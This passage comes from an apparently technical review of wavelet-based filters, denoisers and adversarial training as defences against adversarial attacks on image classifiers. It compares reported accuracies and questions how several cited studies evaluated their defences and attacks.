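| none | 100 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 49.1 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| Iterative FGSM | 14.1 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| C&W | 4.8 | 85.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

Wavelet denoising alone was less effective than JPEG compression against every attack here except C&W, though it did less harm to clean images. Adding it to pixel deflection raised accuracy by only 1.3 to 4 points. Pixel deflection was surprisingly effective, given that it replaces only about 0.1% of the pixels and leaves nearly all of the perturbation in place. Many of these adversarial images were probably so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any disturbance moved them back across it.

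The same paper compares thresholding rules after pixel deflection. Accuracy on clean pictures was 98.9% with BayesShrink but only 39.5% with hard thresholding. Prakash and colleagues attribute the difference to hard thresholding blurring the picture too much, and *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the same reason for using soft thresholding. But at equal thresholds, hard thresholding can't remove more detail than soft thresholding, because both delete the same coefficients and soft thresholding also shrinks the others. The low accuracy therefore suggests that the hard threshold was much higher.

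The simplest filter keeps LL and discards all three detail bands. Zheng (2020), in *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that a network had classified correctly. The filter lowered accuracy on the clean pictures from 100% to 89%, but raised it from 0% to 68% against iterative FGSM with a budget of 0.03. The filter would also remove nearly all of SSAH's perturbation. By the estimates in the section on visibility, only about 3% of the perturbation's energy on ImageNet is in LL, so the typical change per pixel value would fall from 0.88 brightness steps to about 0.15. An attack on LL alone would pass through unchanged if the filter used the same wavelet and block alignment.

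### Choosing which bands to drop

Discarding every detail band is wasteful if the attacker changed only some of them. Soleymani, Dabouei and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Iris Examples Using Wavelet Decomposition*, designed an early defence for iris recognition that chooses the bands separately for each picture:

1. Split the iris image into 16 equal bands with two levels of Haar wavelet packets.
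2. Pass each band through its own denoising network, trained on clean irises.
3. Divide the change in each band by the average change for clean irises.
4. Set the N bands with the highest ratios to zero and rebuild the image.
5. Flag the original as adversarial if the rebuilt image gets a different label.

With six bands removed, the success rate was 81.23% against FGSM and 75.59% against its iterative version, compared with 12.57% and 8.31% with only one removed. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 99.10% to 97.87% as the number of removed bands rose from one to seven. Denoising the remaining bands as well raised the success rates slightly, to 81.65% and 77.59% with six bands removed.

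The success rates probably cover only attacked irises. Soleymani and colleagues describe them as covering equal numbers of clean and attacked irises, but in that case a defence that handled almost all the clean ones correctly would have scored far above 12.57%.

Dropping bands does little harm here, partly because iris recognition relies mainly on low and lower-middle frequencies. It may do more harm to a classifier that has to distinguish dog breeds by their fur. The attacks were also not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about it could spread the change over more than six bands or concentrate it in the lowest ones.

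### Attacks that account for the filter

A filter can look effective only because the attacker computed the perturbation without it. In a white-box test, the attacker should compute gradients through the filter. This is easy for soft thresholding with a fixed threshold T, because the slope is 0 for coefficients with magnitude below T and 1 for those above it. The gradient therefore directs the attack towards large coefficients, where changes pass through the filter.

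If a filter has no useful gradient, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). At each step, the attacker runs the real filter and classifier, then computes the gradient as if the filter had left the picture unchanged. This often works because a filtered picture has to resemble the original for the classifier to recognise it. Zheng notes that BPDA's designers had already used it to break pixel deflection.

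Zheng's own defence gives the classifier two versions of each picture, one denoised with BayesShrink and one rebuilt from the low-frequency LL band. Against iterative FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the classifier kept 55% accuracy when the attacker ignored the defence and 4% when the attacker partly adapted to it. With a limit of 0.005, the figures were 93% and 48%.

The adapted attack was still only a partial test. The attacker computed separate changes to the picture and its LL version but could submit only the picture, so half of the perturbation was lost. The attacker also left out the denoising step. This may explain why C&W, which makes its changes as small as possible, still left accuracy at 97%. Zheng then ran BPDA against the complete defence, and accuracy dropped sharply with enough steps and a large enough budget.

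### Trans-defense

Pramanick and colleagues trained a network to remove perturbations instead of using a fixed threshold. Their denoiser, Trans-defense, receives the picture and its wavelet detail at three scales, and learns to reproduce the clean original. They then retrained the classifier on denoised pictures so it can adapt to any distortion the denoiser introduces.

At each scale, the denoiser adds the three detail bands together before processing them. With the Haar wavelet, the sum for a block with a and b above c and d is:

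LH + HL + HH = (3a − b − c − d) / 2

This measures only how the top-left pixel differs from the other three. If an attacker brightens b and darkens c by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. The network also receives the picture itself, so it can still learn to recognise such changes, but the wavelet input doesn't help it do so.

The table shows accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, with a test budget of 0.05. MI-FGSM is iterative FGSM with momentum. Without a defence, the network's clean accuracy was 92.11%.

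| Defence | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 61.71 | 64.81 | 58.75 |
| Denoiser without retraining | 71.71 | 74.81 | 68.75 |
| Denoiser with retraining | 84.06 | 83.29 | 83.95 |

Without a defence, MI-FGSM reduced accuracy to 1.31%, so the reported improvement is very large. But Pramanick and colleagues don't describe any attack computed through the denoiser, or give clean accuracy with the defence. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Trans-defense's reported accuracy under attack is eight points higher, at a perturbation limit more than one and a half times as large, which is hard to believe without a test against an attack that accounts for the denoiser.

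The first two rows of the table also need checking. The denoiser's accuracy is exactly 10.00 points higher than adversarial training's in all three columns, and for a fourth attack, the basic iterative method. Across all three datasets in the paper, 10 of the 12 differences between these two defences are whole numbers of points, although the accuracies are given to two decimal places. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so one set of figures may contain an error. The 10 to 12 points that Pramanick and colleagues attribute to retraining depend on the second row.

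### JPEG compression and SSAH

At ordinary quality settings, JPEG often rounds the coefficients of the finest cosine patterns in steps of tens of brightness units, while SSAH typically changes a coefficient by less than one unit. Where the clean picture has little detail, the original and altered coefficients both round to zero. At a strong edge, a small change can occasionally push a coefficient past a rounding threshold and shift the rounded value by a whole step, but the attacker would have to plan for this.

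Luo and colleagues don't report a JPEG test for SSAH. The closest evidence comes from the earlier test by Li, He and colleagues, in which purifiers stopped most of SSAH's examples.

Some detail attacks are less fragile. The generator by Santamaria-Pang and colleagues, which edits the finest wavelet bands, still had a high fooling ratio after JPEG compression, but its perturbations were much larger than SSAH's. Surviving compression may therefore depend more on the size of the perturbation than on which wavelet bands are edited.

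### The claim about kernel smoothing

A defender can also filter inside the network, as Wang, Wu and colleagues did by smoothing the filters in its first layer. Anshumaan and colleagues tested their attack, WaveTransform, against this defence and concluded that the attack resists it.

| Bands attacked | CIFAR-10, before smoothing | CIFAR-10, after | Fashion-MNIST, before | Fashion-MNIST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
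| none | 94.38 | 91.92 | 87.88 | 81.29 |
| LL | 3.11 | 2.42 | 59.04 | 57.99 |
| HH | 13.77 | 10.05 | 80.56 | 74.84 |
| all four | 0.16 | 0.11 | 58.36 | 57.84 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing made the network slightly easier to fool, even with attacks through the HH band, where it should have helped most. By contrast, Anshumaan and colleagues report that smoothing raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD by 30 points.

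Anshumaan and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed either attack on the smoothed network, but the figures suggest that they did for WaveTransform. Accuracy under that attack fell from 0.16% to 0.11%, or from 16 to 11 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. WaveTransform's images often lie just past the boundary between two labels. If the researchers had reused images made for the original network, changing its filters would almost certainly have restored the correct label for some of the other 9,984.

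A gain of 30 points under PGD might be expected if the PGD images were reused. In the original tests by Wang, Wu and colleagues, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD by only about eight points. If Anshumaan and colleagues recomputed the WaveTransform images but not the PGD ones, their comparison shows the advantage of knowing about the defence, not of using wavelets. The networks and PGD settings also differed between the two studies, so the larger gain doesn't prove that images were reused.

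Anshumaan and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the attack more successful because it "further attenuates the noise", but weaker noise should normally make the attack less successful. A simpler explanation is that the smoothed network is less accurate even without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, smoothing lowered accuracy under the four-band attack by half a point, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6.6 points. Among images classified correctly before the attack, smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 33.6% to 28.8%, so by this measure the defence helped a little.

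WaveCNet, by Li and colleagues, builds wavelets more directly into the network, using them to shrink its internal feature maps and filter out fine noise. WaveCNets trained only on clean ImageNet pictures classified adversarial images more accurately than the ordinary versions, but they were less robust than networks that combined a feature denoiser with adversarial training.

### Adversarially trained networks

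Anshumaan and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet that had been trained to resist perturbations. The ResNet-50 was trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the WideResNet with TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output near each training image. Luo and colleagues tested SSAH on TRADES and on feature scattering, a form of adversarial training that makes its training examples without using labels, by pushing their internal features away from those of the originals.

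The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with pixel changes limited to about 8/255. The C&W results come from Luo and colleagues. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published networks with exactly the same clean accuracies, so these were probably the same networks.

| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | TRADES | Feature scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.03 | 84.92 | 89.98 |
| WaveTransform | 60.81 | 62.73 | – |
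| SSAH | – | 78.68 | 60.43 |
| C&W | – | 81.24 | 60.60 |
| AutoAttack | about 49 | about 53 | about 37 |

On robust networks, WaveTransform is weaker than the best pixel attacks, leaving accuracy 10 to 12 points higher than AutoAttack does. AutoAttack is an ensemble, but plain PGD also beats WaveTransform, with published accuracies under PGD of roughly 53% for the ResNet-50 and 56% for TRADES. The difference did not show on undefended networks, where both attacks succeeded almost every time.

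A likely reason WaveTransform does less well against robust networks is its fixed step, which is so large for this perturbation budget that the attack can't make the small adjustments these networks may require. A lack of computation is an unlikely cause, since the attack can take up to 400 gradient steps per image. Anshumaan and colleagues give only one result per robust network, without separating the bands. Since adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low frequencies, an attack on LL alone might do nearly as well as one on all four bands.

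SSAH is even weaker against TRADES. It fooled TRADES on only about 7% of the images TRADES had classified correctly, compared with 26% for WaveTransform. This fits the same evidence about low frequencies, because SSAH's wavelet penalty pushes its changes into the detail that these networks use least. SSAH may also have stopped too early, as it may have on VisionMamba. On the CIFAR-100 version of TRADES, accuracy was 49.23% under SSAH, slightly higher than the 48.51% under C&W.

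SSAH's best result against a defended network is on CIFAR-100 with feature scattering, where it reduced accuracy from 74.11% to 4.85%, while C&W reduced it to 25.04%. But feature scattering was already a doubtful benchmark. Its designers had reported about 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, and Croce and Hein reduced this to about 37% two years before Luo and colleagues published SSAH.

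The large gap between SSAH and C&W on CIFAR-100 may come from SSAH's feature loss, not its wavelet penalty. Feature scattering may make the gradients of the label scores misleading without making the features stable. An attack on the features would then exploit weaknesses that C&W misses. Running SSAH without the wavelet penalty against the same network would test this explanation.

Defenders could also train networks on wavelet-based adversarial examples, but every image WaveTransform produces is within the pixel budget that ordinary adversarial training already covers. Adding these images would help only if the wavelet attack exposed weaknesses that PGD missed during training, which seems unlikely because it exposes fewer overall. Wavelet-based training would be more useful against changes outside the usual budget, such as smoothly brightening a sky by 20 steps or removing the texture from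 a bird's feathers.
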